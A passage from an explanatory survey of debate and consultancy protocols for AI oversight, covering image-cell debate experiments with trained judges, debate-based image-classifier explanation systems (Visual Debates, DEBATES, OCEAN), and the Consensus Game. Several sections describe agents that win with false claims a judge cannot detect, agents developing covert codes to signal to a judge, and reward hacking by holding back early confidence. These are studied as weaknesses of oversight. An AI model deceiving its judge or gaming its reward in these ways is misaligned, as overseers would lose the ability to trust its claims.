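Under the other two rules, knowing who revealed each cell improves the judge's accuracy by 1 to 11.5 points. The study suggests that the judge may use the first agent's cells to guess the class it can't see, so the improvement doesn't necessarily show that a judge must understand the protocol. The shuffled controls also have higher selection accuracy in three of these four comparisons, so knowing the source of the evidence doesn't reliably make the claims more truthful.

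### Judges that also see the claim

Hiding the claim from the judge is an odd choice for a model of oversight, because a strong system normally proposes an answer and then supports it. The study therefore also trained judges that receive the first agent's class as an input, and the second agent's class if the rule has one. The table shows their accuracy on MNIST and whitened FashionMNIST.

| Protocol | Turns | MNIST | MNIST, shuffled control | Whitened FashionMNIST | Whitened FashionMNIST, shuffled control |
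|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consultancy | – | 94.4% | – | 75.5% | – |
| attack only | 2 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| attack only | 4 | 88.9% | 87.9% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| early naming | 2 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 76.1% | 74.3% |
| early naming | 4 | 88.3% | 88.1% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| late naming | 2 | 94.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| late naming | 4 | 88.8% | 87.6% | 66.8% | 66.0% |

Debate has no clear advantage here either. Its best result on MNIST is 94.1%, compared with 94.4% for consultancy. Early naming is 0.6 points ahead on whitened FashionMNIST, but each score comes from a single trained judge and has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the 10,000 test images. Hiding who revealed the cells now changes the result by at most 2.4 points, and sometimes improves it.

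Four-turn debates do much worse than two-turn debates, and the study found no clear explanation. The agents' limited search may be part of the cause, since an agent that compares only six cells per turn can easily miss a good one.

In economics, Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied decision makers who get verifiable information from interested parties. They found that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is well informed and strategically sophisticated, and that it can make up for a lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. This fits the image results, where an opponent protected the fixed judge from a full-strength consultant but added little once the judge had learned what to expect.

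Further runs in the same study suggest that the trained judges became harder to exploit. On whitened FashionMNIST, judge accuracy rose from 73.5% when the consultant searched 324 masks to 76.6% when it searched 1,296. On CIFAR10, it rose from 45.0% with 144 masks to 47.0% with 1,296. With the fixed judge, by contrast, a stronger consultant had made less accurate claims. Training the judge was much more useful on whitened FashionMNIST than on CIFAR10. Averaging a similar network's predictions over all random masks gave 64.6% accuracy on whitened FashionMNIST, 12 points below the best consultancy result, but 46.1% on CIFAR10, less than one point below it.

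### Why the judge agrees with the agent

For every protocol in the last table, judge accuracy and selection accuracy differ by at most 0.13 points. The judge has learned to almost always adopt the first agent's claim.

The agent is rewarded for the judge's score, not for telling the truth, so it names whichever class the judge will score highest. A judge that gave every claim the same high score would often be wrong, and training would correct it. When the agent makes a false claim and the cells offer some sign of this, the judge learns to give that combination of claim and cells a lower score. The agent then does better with a true claim, and once most claims are true, the judge does best by agreeing with them.

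Suppose the image shows a 3. With the best available cells, the judge would give the claim "3" a score of 0.9 and the claim "8" a score of 0.6. The judge would agree with either claim, but the agent names 3 because its score is higher. The agent's honesty depends on the difference between the two scores, but each transcript contains only one of them.

Even a well-trained judge misses some lies. Four cells aren't enough to expose every false claim, so for some images a false class still gets the highest score, and the agent names it even though it can see the whole image. Training cannot remove these cases if the judge can't distinguish these false claims from true ones.

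Under consultancy, the judge agreed with the false claims as well as the true ones, so its agreement doesn't help a person reading the exchange tell whether a particular claim is true. False claims made up 5.6% of the total on MNIST and 24.5% on whitened FashionMNIST. The judge's confidence is more useful. In the run with 76.6% accuracy, it gave the claims an average probability of 77.8%, so its overall confidence was about right. But this average doesn't show whether the judge was less confident about the false claims than about the true ones.

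The cells may not help the reader much either. Under early naming, agents that name the same class still have no reason to show informative cells, yet the judge's accuracy rises from 58% to 94% once it can see the claims. The claims could account for almost all of that increase. The accuracy of the judges that saw only cells is better evidence that the cells identify the class, especially the consultancy judge's 95.8%. But that judge had practised on tens of thousands of selections made for it, and a person without this practice might find the same cells meaningless. A trained judge can also learn a private code, as in the Merlin-Arthur examples, and high accuracy doesn't rule this out.

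### A judge that only rates the claim

In another design, later abandoned, the judge had a single output, the probability that the first agent's claim was correct. The first agent tried to raise this number and the second tried to lower it. People often use language models as judges in a similar way, but the design failed here. For ten of the 13 judges, selection accuracy ended between 9.8% and 10.3%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. The other three used the attack-only rule, and the best of them reached 20.4%.

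Meanwhile, the judges' training error fell steadily, probably because their task becomes easy when the agent's claims are bad. If the agent names classes at random, nine claims in ten are false, and a judge that rates every claim as probably false is right 90% of the time. Such a judge gives the agent no reason to choose a true claim over a false one. A judge that must assign probabilities to all ten classes can't do well this way, because it has to identify the right class.

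The study concludes that experimenters should train the judge to produce exactly the answer they want from the protocol. For judges without special training, it recommends asking how likely each agent's answer is to be correct, rather than who won. It leaves open how to train a judge on questions with a thousand possible answers or free-text answers, where the judge can't assign a probability to every option.

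### Adding symbols to the evidence

The agents in these experiments can show cells but can't explain them. To test a very simple form of argument, the study let an agent attach one of two symbols to each cell it revealed. The symbols had no meaning at first, so any meaning had to develop during training. If the agents had used them to pass on some of their analysis, the judge could have done better with the same four cells.

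The experiment used late naming and judges that saw the claim. Each version with symbols had a matching version without them, in which the agents searched the same number of masks.

| Protocol | Whitened FashionMNIST, without symbols | With symbols | CIFAR10, without symbols | With symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consultancy | 73.5% | 72.5% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| two-turn debate | 71.7% | 71.9% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
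| four-turn debate | 63.8% | 63.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

The symbols made no useful difference, although the agents used them and the judge responded to them. In debates, the first agent mostly used its symbols to repeat its claim, which the judge could already see. Between 70% and 87% of the information in those symbols was about the claim. In all the debates, less than 2% of the information in any symbol was about the true class beyond what the claim conveyed. According to the study, a useful code might exist that training failed to find.

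On CIFAR10, all the versions in this table searched 144 masks, so differences in search don't complicate the comparison as they do in some other cases. The two-turn debate without symbols was about one point ahead of consultancy, a lead the study reports as statistically insignificant.

### How much small networks can settle

The judges are small image classifiers with two convolutional layers, and those given the claim use a narrower network than those that aren't. The study doesn't rule out that a larger judge might learn to use the opponent's cells in ways these networks can't, or that doing so might be more useful on more complicated images.

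Debate also has the same handicap as with the fixed judge, since the opponent's cells replace some of the consultant's. In theory, the reply is added to the first agent's argument, so a judge can ignore it and do as well as in consultancy. Here, a judge that ignored the opponent's cells would have only half as much evidence as in consultancy. Debate's failure to beat consultancy therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that the opponent's cells were not much more useful to the judge than the ones they replaced.

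The judge's main weakness here is also a lack of evidence, while the theorem concerns a lack of computing power. The study points out that a judge with unlimited computing power and only four cells would have no use for arguments, because it could work out everything that follows from those cells itself. Arguments help a judge that has the relevant facts but can't process them all. Any advantage of debate may therefore be larger on tasks that are hard to compute than on tasks where most of the input is hidden. Vision-language models would be a natural next test because they can discuss what a cell shows, but the study notes that their earlier training already makes them tend towards honesty. It suggests also running the same debates without text, to separate the effects of that training from those of the protocol.

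## Image classifiers explained or replaced by opposed agents

In the experiments with pixels and cells, two agents helped a judge that could see only part of an image. Researchers in explainable AI have used similar pairs of agents to show people how an image classifier reaches its decisions. In some of their systems, the agents argue about a class that the classifier has already chosen, and they can't change it. This post-hoc explanation doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, so the main question is whether it is faithful to what the classifier computes. In an ante-hoc system, the agents' dialogue produces the class, so a bad argument can lead to a wrong answer. According to *Object-Centric Explananda via Agent Negotiation* (Teoh, 2025), ante-hoc systems also take more effort to design and are often less accurate.

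### Arguing about a decision already made

*Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022; published in conference proceedings in 2024) introduced Visual Debates, a post-hoc system for explaining image classifiers. It works on classifiers with one part that turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers, and another that turns the features into a class. The system replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a codebook, a limited set of patterns learned from many images, so that the agents have definite options to choose from. A second classifier, the surrogate, learns to predict the original classifier's answer from these entries.

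The agents then take turns choosing entries, one to support the original classifier's answer and the other to oppose it. In one debate about a photograph of a cat, the supporter picks features for "cat" and the opponent picks features for "wild", the class for wild animals.

In each round of Teoh's scoring system, the surrogate receives only that round's two features. If its confidence in the original answer stays within a set threshold of its confidence with all the features, the supporter gains a point and the opponent loses one. Otherwise, the opponent gains a point and the supporter loses one. In the invented example below, the threshold is 0.10, and the surrogate gives "cat" a confidence of 0.92 with all the features.

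| Round | Confidence in "cat" from the round's two features | Change | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.02 | +1 | −1 |

After the last round, each agent makes a final claim, and the surrogate makes a prediction from only the features the agents chose. If the prediction matches only one claim, the agent that made it gains another point and the other agent loses one. If the surrogate predicts "cat" here, the supporter ends with 2 points and the opponent with −2. The payoffs are therefore strictly opposed, as in the debates of Irving and colleagues.

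The scoring threshold applies to changes in either direction, so the opponent can win a round with a feature that isn't evidence against the classifier's answer. Suppose the surrogate's confidence in "cat" is 0.60 with all the features, and two features raise it to 0.95. The opponent gets the point, even though both features may favour "cat".

The agents are trained with reinforcement learning by playing many debates against each other, while the surrogate learns from the original classifier's answers. Because the game is finite and zero-sum, it has an equilibrium in which every argument is a best reply to the previous one. This doesn't guarantee high-quality debates, so training also aims to keep the number of features under consideration small. It also pushes the two agents to choose different features while keeping each agent's own choices coherent.

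The first version of the paper, *Visual Debates*, used the MNIST digits and SHAPE, a set of geometric images, for "subjective validation" before turning to AFHQ, which contains high-resolution photographs of animal faces. Simple images suit this purpose because anyone can see what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 and tell whether the agents have found it. However, inspecting the debates can show only that they look sensible, and they can look sensible even if the classifier used other features. The revised version also measured faithfulness and how often the agents reached a consensus.

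### Agents with private opinions

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier work, develops the idea further by letting agents disagree about what an argument supports. In its example, two agents discuss whether to go to a pizzeria. One mentions pineapple on the pizza as a reason not to go, but the other likes pineapple and counts it as a reason to go. Each agent keeps a private record of which arguments support a conclusion and which attack it, and the agents share a record of the arguments exchanged.

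When the conclusion is an image classifier's prediction, the arguments are again codebook entries, but each class has its own codebook and its own agent. For each image, the agent for the classifier's top-ranked class is the proponent, and the agent for the second-ranked class is the opponent. They alternate, adding one feature per turn, and each gets the same number of turns.

Each agent also has a private classifier, which computes the agent's confidence in the prediction from the features the agent has so far. If the opponent adds a feature and the proponent's confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.62, the proponent records the feature as an attack with a strength of 0.08. If the proponent's confidence rises to 0.74 instead, it records the feature as a support with a strength of 0.04, even if the opponent added it as an attack.

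Every feature bears directly on the prediction. As in the games with image cells, an agent can reply to a feature only with another feature. It cannot attack an argument, for instance by pointing out that a supposed ear is really a leaf.

An agent's reward at each step is its initial stance (+1 for the proponent, −1 for the opponent) multiplied by its current confidence in the prediction. A proponent with a confidence of 0.80 receives 0.80, and an opponent with a confidence of 0.30 receives −0.30. The opponent's best possible reward is 0, which it gets when it has no confidence in the prediction. A separate part of the training encourages each agent to argue for its own class.

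These rewards differ from those in a debate before a judge. They add up to 0.50 (0.80 − 0.30) rather than zero. More importantly, each agent's confidence comes from its own private classifier, so an agent earns nothing directly by changing the other's mind. It does well by remaining convinced of its own position. Kori and colleagues describe the agents as trained to disagree.

The exchange ends when both agents take the same side, or when new features are too similar to earlier ones to add much information. The system checks for this by averaging the dissimilarity between the latest feature and all the previous ones.

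### A faithful account of an untrained classifier

Kori and colleagues tested the method on AFHQ and on FFHQ, a set of photographs of human faces. They used three versions of each of two standard image classifiers, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. They trained one version on correct labels and another on data with 10% of the labels randomly switched, and left the third untrained with random weights.

They measured faithfulness (the paper's "completeness") as the share of test images on which the surrogate, given the features from the exchange, predicts the same class as the original classifier. For comparison, they adapted the measure to established explanation methods. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT trace a classifier's output back to regions or pixels of the image, and LIME alters parts of the image and measures how the output changes. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121, with the classifier's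 own accuracy in the second column.

| Images and training | Classifier's accuracy | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | LIME | Free Argumentative Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, correct labels | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Animals, some labels switched | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Animals, untrained | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Human faces, correct labels | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
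| Human faces, some labels switched | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Human faces, untrained | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

The last row matters most for anyone using such exchanges to check a decision. The untrained classifier was right about human faces only 48% of the time, yet the surrogate reproduced 97% of its answers. A faithful explanation of a bad classifier has to reproduce its mistakes, so this isn't a defect in the method, but it does mean that high faithfulness is no evidence that a decision is right.

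The comparison with the other methods is also uneven, because Free Argumentative Exchanges include a surrogate that has learned to imitate the classifier, while Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not. Some of the lead may therefore come from the imitation rather than from the agents' choice of features.

A surrogate can also diverge from the classifier it represents. On animal faces with correct labels, DenseNet-121 classified 96% of the images correctly, while its surrogate, given each image's full set of codebook entries, classified 78% correctly, so the two must have disagreed on at least 18% of the images. When the surrogate instead received the features from the exchanges, it agreed with the classifier 99% of the time. The agents apparently found features that lead the surrogate to the classifier's answer, but this doesn't show that the classifier relied on those features. A selection that reliably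 produces the right label can even be a covert code, like the sea in the boat photographs.

Kori and colleagues defend the surrogate by arguing that such models are standard in explainable AI and that theirs learns to match the classifier. However, Teoh and colleagues, who include all three Visual Debates authors, later wrote that relying on surrogates had limited that system's faithfulness.

### What agreement between the agents means

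Kori and colleagues measured consensus, the share of exchanges in which both agents end up favouring the same class. One might hope that such agreement would distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

| Images and classifier | Correct labels | Some labels switched | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, DenseNet-121 | 24% | 44% | 26% |
| Animals, ResNet-18 | 57% | 89% | 13% |
| Human faces, DenseNet-121 | 42% | 54% | 9% |
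| Human faces, ResNet-18 | 31% | 90% | 45% |

In every row, consensus is highest for the classifier trained with some wrong labels. Kori and colleagues expected this, because wrong labels mix the features of different classes, so each agent's features carry information about the other's class. They also conclude that agents reach less consensus about untrained classifiers. That is true relative to the classifier trained with some wrong labels, but in two of the four rows the untrained classifier produced slightly or clearly more consensus than the one trained on correct labels.

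Disagreement between the agents doesn't indicate that the classifier is wrong either. After normal training, DenseNet-121 classified 96% of the animal faces correctly, but the agents agreed on only 24% of them.

For an untrained DenseNet-121 on animal faces, the opponent finished with the proponent's original class in 77% of exchanges, but the two agents agreed at the end in only 26%. In at least 51% of exchanges, therefore, the opponent ended with the proponent's original class after the proponent had abandoned it.

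### Features without names

Even a perfectly faithful exchange is little use to someone who can't tell what the features are. A codebook entry is an averaged pattern with no name, and the viewer sees a highlighted region of the image. Teoh objects that these regions are often ambiguous and don't clearly correspond to recognisable objects or parts. If an agent highlights a patch of fur between the eye and the ear, it could be referring to the fur's colour, its texture or the shape of the head.

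Unlike the pixels and cells used in other games, which are parts of the image, a codebook entry is only the closest stored match for a feature. The agents' evidence is therefore approximate from the start, and the viewer has no way to see how good the approximation is.

In the examples they examined, Kori and colleagues found that the agents focused on different but meaningful regions. They acknowledge that more is needed, and suggest asking experts in a field to attach meanings to the features or replacing the codebooks with a method that identifies objects. Teoh and colleagues later took the second approach, using agents that share a payoff. Kori and colleagues also leave open whether the exchanges can reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph.

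### Letting the dialogue decide

*Interpretable Image Classification Through an Argumentative Dialog Between Encoders* (Thauvin, Herbin and colleagues, 2024) presents DEBATES, an ante-hoc system designed to tell similar species apart using arguments that people can read. Its two agents follow written rules and receive no rewards, so despite its name, it isn't a debate in the sense of a game with opposed payoffs. The agents conflict because they have different information.

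The Prototype agent has access to the labelled example images, or prototypes, that look most like the new image, as measured by the pretrained network DINO or its successor DINOv2. The Attribute agent uses the network CLIP to detect describable properties in the image, such as a black head or an orange beak. Both agents have access to the prototypes' attributes, but only the Prototype agent has their classes at the start, and only the Attribute agent has the attributes CLIP detected in the new image.

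The dialogue proceeds as follows:

- The Prototype agent takes the five most similar prototypes and proposes the most common class among them.
- The Attribute agent asks why.
- The Prototype agent cites a similar prototype of that class.
- The Attribute agent objects if the image and the prototype differ in some attribute, or concedes if it finds no difference.
- The Prototype agent can reject a detected attribute if all of the similar prototypes contradict it. Otherwise it accepts the attribute, and any prototype it cites later must match it.
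- When the agents have no more arguments about a class, the Prototype agent proposes the next one, until they have discussed every class among the five prototypes.

Thauvin and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of an albatross that could be a Laysan or a Sooty. To keep the example short, they use only three similar prototypes, two Laysans and one Sooty, so the Prototype agent first proposes Laysan and cites one of the Laysan prototypes. The Attribute agent objects that the photographed bird has an orange beak and the prototype does not. The Prototype agent replies that none of the similar prototypes has an orange beak, so the detection is probably wrong, and cites the other Laysan. It next proposes Sooty, but withdraws the proposal after the Attribute agent objects that the Sooty prototype has a black head and the photographed bird does not.

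A simple rule, rather than either agent, determines the final class. It subtracts the number of arguments against each class from the number for it, and the class with the highest result wins. In a tie, the class proposed first wins. Laysan has three arguments for it, the two prototypes and the reply about the beak, and one against, so it scores 2. Sooty has one for and one against, so it scores 0 and Laysan wins.

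This makes DEBATES unlike the post-hoc systems in how it combines arguments:

| System | What combines the arguments | What determines the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Debates | a neural network in each agent, which produces that agent's final claim | the original classifier, before the debate |
| Free Argumentative Exchanges | a private classifier in each agent | the original classifier, before the exchange |
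| DEBATES | a count of arguments for and against each class | the count |

A reader of a DEBATES transcript can repeat the count by hand and confirm that it leads to the predicted class. They can also look at the photograph to see whether the beak is orange, which is much easier than checking a codebook entry. The dialogue doesn't explain why DINO scores two images as similar or why CLIP detects an attribute, and it isn't meant to.

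However, the count is crude, because a close match with a prototype has no more weight than a distant one. A successful reply also only offsets the objection it answers, so in the albatross example the mistaken objection about the beak still counts against Laysan. And because the Attribute agent raises every suitable difference it finds, several false detections could outweigh a good match.

### Accuracy and debugging

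Thauvin and colleagues tested DEBATES on 200 species of bird and 102 kinds of flower. The bird dataset, CUB-200, comes with 312 attributes for the colours and shapes of body parts. The flower dataset has none, so they used 1,118 attributes that a language model generated. The training images served as prototypes, 5,994 for the birds and 1,030 for the flowers. As a baseline, they classified each image by its five most similar prototypes, with no Attribute agent.

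| Method | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Five nearest prototypes, DINO | 68.72% | 80.92% |
| DEBATES with DINO | 70.29% | 83.67% |
| Five nearest prototypes, DINOv2 | 86.65% | 99.67% |
| DEBATES with DINOv2 | 86.69% | 99.67% |

With the weaker network, DINO, the dialogue raises accuracy by 1.57 percentage points for birds and 2.75 for flowers. With DINOv2 it adds almost nothing; a gain of 0.04 points amounts to two or three images in a test set of about 6,000. According to Thauvin and colleagues, one network has less influence when the other is much better. In a separate test, CLIP classified 56.13% of the birds correctly from attributes written by a language model, compared with 86.65% for DINOv2.

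DEBATES with DINOv2 also beats two well-known interpretable classifiers on the birds, ProtoPNet (80.2%) and Concept Bottleneck Models (80.1%). The dialogue contributes little to this lead, because the nearest prototypes alone already reach 86.65%. Still, the readable decision process does not reduce accuracy here, although one would expect a loss from Teoh's account of ante-hoc systems.

The stronger case for DEBATES is that its transcripts helped people find faults. When the agents disagree about a class or an attribute, at least one of them must be misleading the classification, so Thauvin and colleagues searched the dialogues for conflicts. They found that DINO treats all pictures of a bird held in a hand as similar, whatever the species, and does the same with pictures of a flower with a bee. Both DINO and DINOv2 group together birds at a feeder. Other conflicts came from attributes that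 CLIP wrongly detected or from dataset errors, such as pictures of the yellow-bellied flycatcher that lack the label for a yellow belly.

Some of these faults are easy to correct. Thauvin and colleagues removed prototypes until birds held in a hand no longer appeared in the dialogues. This took 73 removals and eliminated 13 errors on the test set, or about 0.2% of the images. The gain is small, but it shows that people can read the arguments, identify a wrong reason and fix it. The faithfulness scores and consensus rates of the post-hoc systems cannot show this. However, the readers were the system's developers, and they were searching for faults across many dialogues. The test did not cover the different task of deciding whether to trust a single prediction. In a doctoral thesis, Thauvin extends the approach to a dialogue between a person and a model, in which users themselves identify and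 correct unexpected behaviour.

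## Classifiers and judges served by agents that share a payoff

The two agents in OCEAN, an image classifier by Teoh and colleagues, gain or lose together. By contrast, Kori and colleagues rewarded each agent for staying convinced of its own position, and Thauvin and colleagues gave their agents no rewards. As in DEBATES, the agents' dialogue produces the class. The shared payoff removes the incentive to mislead the other agent, the danger debate is meant to contain, but neither agent has a special reason to look for the other's mistakes.

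### Choosing objects in turn

OCEAN first divides the image into slots, which are lists of numbers each meant to describe one object. Slot Attention produces them by starting with a fixed number of random slots and refining them in several passes. The slots compete for the parts of the image, because the weights that link a part to the slots must add up to one. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the slots, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt image and the original, so nobody has to label the objects. The decoder can also draw each slot as a separate small picture for a person to look at.

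The agents then take turns. On its turn, an agent picks one slot and names a class, based on all the slots either agent has picked so far.

Each agent has two memories. The memory for choosing takes in every slot before the game starts, so the agent knows what is available. The memory for classifying starts empty and takes in only the slots the agents have picked, so the class an agent names depends only on the displayed slots. Without this separation, an agent could recognise the class from the whole image and then display any objects it liked. The choice of slots still depends on the whole image, however, so the agents could develop a code like the sea and sky in the boat example. The classifying memory also receives each slot's number, which gives the agents a second way to signal.

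Under Teoh's aggregation rule, the system predicts a class if both agents named it on their latest turns, and otherwise makes no prediction. It has no judge, and it doesn't weigh one agent's confidence against the other's.

Training games last a fixed number of turns, six in the main experiments. For new images, Teoh tried three rules for ending a game:

- **Consensus:** The agents name the same class. In the main version, their confidence must also exceed 70%.
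- **Repetition:** An agent picks a slot that is already on display, which suggests that no other slot would be more useful.
- **Falling confidence:** A new slot makes an agent less confident than before.

Under the consensus rule, agents sometimes picked a pointless slot just so they could announce that they agreed. Teoh therefore let agents agree before picking a slot.

### One reward for two agents

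In Teoh's first design, both agents received 1 if they agreed on the true class, 0 if they agreed on a wrong one and −1 if they disagreed. Agents therefore scored higher for sharing a mistake than for disagreeing, although Teoh describes the payoff as penalising disagreement and blind agreement. If one agent is certain to name a wrong class, the other gets 0 for naming the same class and −1 for naming the right one.

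This payoff also arrived only at the end of the game, which gave the agents too little feedback, and they learned poor strategies. The final version rewards every turn:

r = p − p₀

Here p is the probability the agent gives to the true class, and p₀ is a baseline, either zero or the probability of guessing correctly. With seven classes, the guessing baseline is 1/7, so an agent that gives the true class a probability of 0.60 receives about 0.46. The reward favours slots that make the true class clear early.

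The agents learn to maximise a shared utility:

U(π₁, π₂) = E[r(C₁, C₂, Y)]

The two agents have strategies π₁ and π₂ and make final claims C₁ and C₂. Y is the true class, and E is the average over many games. Each agent's classifier also learns directly from the true labels, as an ordinary classifier does.

The per-turn reward contains no term for agreement, but two classifiers that receive the same slots and learn from the same labels will usually agree. Teoh added a term that encouraged agreement and saw no significant effect on how often the agents agreed.

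Teoh and colleagues also tried a relative reward, the agent's probability for the true class minus the other agent's probability on the previous turn. If the second agent reaches 0.80, it earns 0.20 when the first agent was at 0.60, but 0.50 when the first agent was at 0.30, even though the final answer is no better. Agents could therefore hold back their early confidence to make later progress look larger. Teoh and colleagues dropped the relative reward because of this risk of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, even though it had made learning more efficient. Under the absolute reward, agents score lower if they hold back confidence.

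Another shortcut appeared when Teoh let classification errors reshape the slots directly. Empty slots, which corresponded to no object, began to carry enough information to identify the class, so the agents could succeed without showing any object. Teoh then alternated between updating the slots with the agents fixed and updating the agents with the slots fixed. In the main version, this left empty slots as no more than 5% of the agents' choices on one family of images but still 22% on another. Teoh attributes the higher figure to images with few objects relative to the number of slots.

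### The cost in accuracy

The CLEVR-Hans images are computer-generated scenes of coloured geometric solids. Each class follows a rule, such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes and CLEVR-Hans7 has seven. In the training images, some classes also share an irrelevant feature, such as the large cube always being grey. The confounded test images keep this regularity, and the non-confounded ones drop it. Multi-dSprites images contain up to four flat coloured shapes each, and Teoh wrote five rules to define their classes.

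The table compares the main version of OCEAN with ResNet-18 and with a classifier that receives all the slots at once. Game length is the average number of slots the agents presented.

| Test images | ResNet-18 | Classifier with all slots | OCEAN | OCEAN's game length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans7, confounded | 90.3% | 86.7% | 77.6% | 3.2 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, non-confounded | 83.5% | 86.7% | 70.2% | 3.4 |
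| CLEVR-Hans3, confounded | 93.1% | 86.6% | 78.5% | 2.1 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, non-confounded | 60.9% | 85.6% | 52.6% | 2.5 |
| Multi-dSprites | 83.2% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 2.9 |

ResNet-18 used sharper images, 224 pixels wide instead of 64. The classifier with all slots is a closer comparison because it used the same resolution as OCEAN, and OCEAN trails it by 8 to 33 points. Teoh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the agents' limited view, since they classify an image from two or three objects. They also found that requiring more confidence before a game could end made the games longer and the predictions more accurate. The repetition rule did worse than the consensus rule on CLEVR-Hans7, scoring 65.6% on the confounded images.

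Teoh also varied the number of agents on the non-confounded CLEVR-Hans7 images. One agent reached 67.6%, two reached 70.2% and three reached 68.5%. Teoh had tuned the settings for two agents and suspects that a single agent with its own settings might score higher. The pair declined to answer when its members disagreed, and it was right on 75.7% of the images it answered. The single agent answered every image, so a fair comparison would let it decline the same share.

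### Agreement without correctness

OCEAN's rule uses only agreement between the agents as a sign of reliability, so it matters how often they agree on a wrong class. The reported figures are enough to calculate this, because every correct prediction requires agreement.

| Test images | Agents agreed | Correct | Agreed on a wrong class | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans7, confounded | 94.6% | 77.6% | 17.0% | 5.4% |
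| CLEVR-Hans7, non-confounded | 92.7% | 70.2% | 22.5% | 7.3% |
| CLEVR-Hans3, confounded | 97.9% | 78.5% | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans3, non-confounded | 97.1% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 2.9% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, accuracy fell by 26 points when the spurious correlations disappeared, but agreement fell by less than one point, so someone tracking only agreement would have noticed almost no change.

Agreement is good evidence of a correct answer when the agents make independent mistakes. Suppose there are three classes, and each of two agents is right 55% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two. If the errors are independent, the agents agree on the true class in 0.55² = 30% of cases and on a wrong one in 2 × 0.225² = 10%. They agree in only 40% of cases, but when they do, they are right three times out of four. OCEAN's agents agreed in 97% of the non-confounded CLEVR-Hans3 games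 and were right in 54% of those.

The agents' errors are far from independent, because both agents receive slots from the same encoder, learn from the same labels on the same training images, and see each other's evidence. If grey cubes always accompany a class in training, both agents can learn to rely on the grey colour. In one of Teoh's examples, the image shows a large cube and a large cylinder, but the agents settle on the class for small cubes and small spheres as soon as they detect a small red cube.

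Teoh blames slots that mix an object's size, colour and shape, which makes it hard to rely on one property and ignore another. That may be part of the reason, but the classifier with all slots was right on 85.6% of the same images. That classifier trained its own slots, so the comparison isn't exact, but mixed slots evidently don't always ruin accuracy. Another likely cause is that the agents stop early. The rule for a large cube and a large cylinder requires two objects, and in another example the agents were confident after seeing one large grey cube.

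A reader who knows the rule can catch that last mistake, because one cube can't satisfy a rule that requires two objects. This is an advantage of showing whole objects, and participants in a small survey also rated OCEAN's explanations highly. But a reader who doesn't know the rule can't catch the mistake this way, and sees two agents that agree about a clearly visible cube.

Teoh tested whether the agents' agreement is more meaningful when they have different information, by letting each agent see and select only half of the slots in the non-confounded CLEVR-Hans7 images. The agents agreed in 74.6% of games, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 52.9%. They agreed on a wrong class for 21.7% of the images, about as often as before, so dividing the slots mostly replaced correct predictions with missing ones.

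### Sharing a payoff without the true label

Both of OCEAN's payoffs contain Y, the true class, so, like the first shared payoff in the digit example, they cannot be calculated for unlabelled questions. The non-confounded images show how badly habits learned from labelled images can transfer. In a debate, the judge's verdict determines the payoffs, so the agents can continue to train on unlabelled questions, although the verdict may be wrong.

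A shared payoff can also be defined without labels. OCEAN's game is named after the Consensus Game, which Jacob and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. Teoh explains that a language model can answer a question or judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and that the two procedures often conflict. The Consensus Game treats them as two agents. The generator receives a question and a random instruction to give a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees the question and the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both agents gain if the guess is right.

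Suppose the question is the capital of Australia and the possible answers are Canberra and Sydney. The agents earn the highest payoff if "correct" leads to Canberra and "incorrect" to Sydney. They earn exactly the same if they reverse the two. To prevent arbitrary conventions, the game penalises each agent for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The utility of the generator, for example, is

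u = ½ Σ π_G(y | v) π_D(v | y) − λD

The sum runs over the two instructions v and all candidate answers y. π_G is the generator's probability of giving an answer, and π_D is the discriminator's probability of guessing the instruction. D measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The game's only information about the truth comes from how the model already answers and judges. If the model favours Sydney in both procedures, the agents will settle on Sydney, and the payoff gives neither a reason to disagree. The game can make a model more consistent, which helps when one procedure is right and the other can be brought into line with it, but it cannot correct an error that both share.

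### Three ways for language models to argue

Experimenters can change the goals of language-model agents by changing their instructions. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared three goals in theory and in experiments. In their model, two agents start with different answers to a yes-or-no question and exchange messages, and a judge decides.

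| Protocol | What each agent tries to increase | Equilibrium used to measure the judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive debate | the probability that the judge picks its answer | the worst for the judge |
| Consensus-seeking debate | the probability that both agents give the same answer | the best for the judge |
| Collaborative debate | the information its message adds about the true answer | the best for the judge |

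An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent can increase its payoff by changing only its own strategy. The collaborative payoff is I(Y; m | X₀, M), where m is the agent's message, X₀ contains the initial answers and reasons, and M contains the earlier messages. This payoff is zero when the message leaves the uncertainty about Y unchanged.

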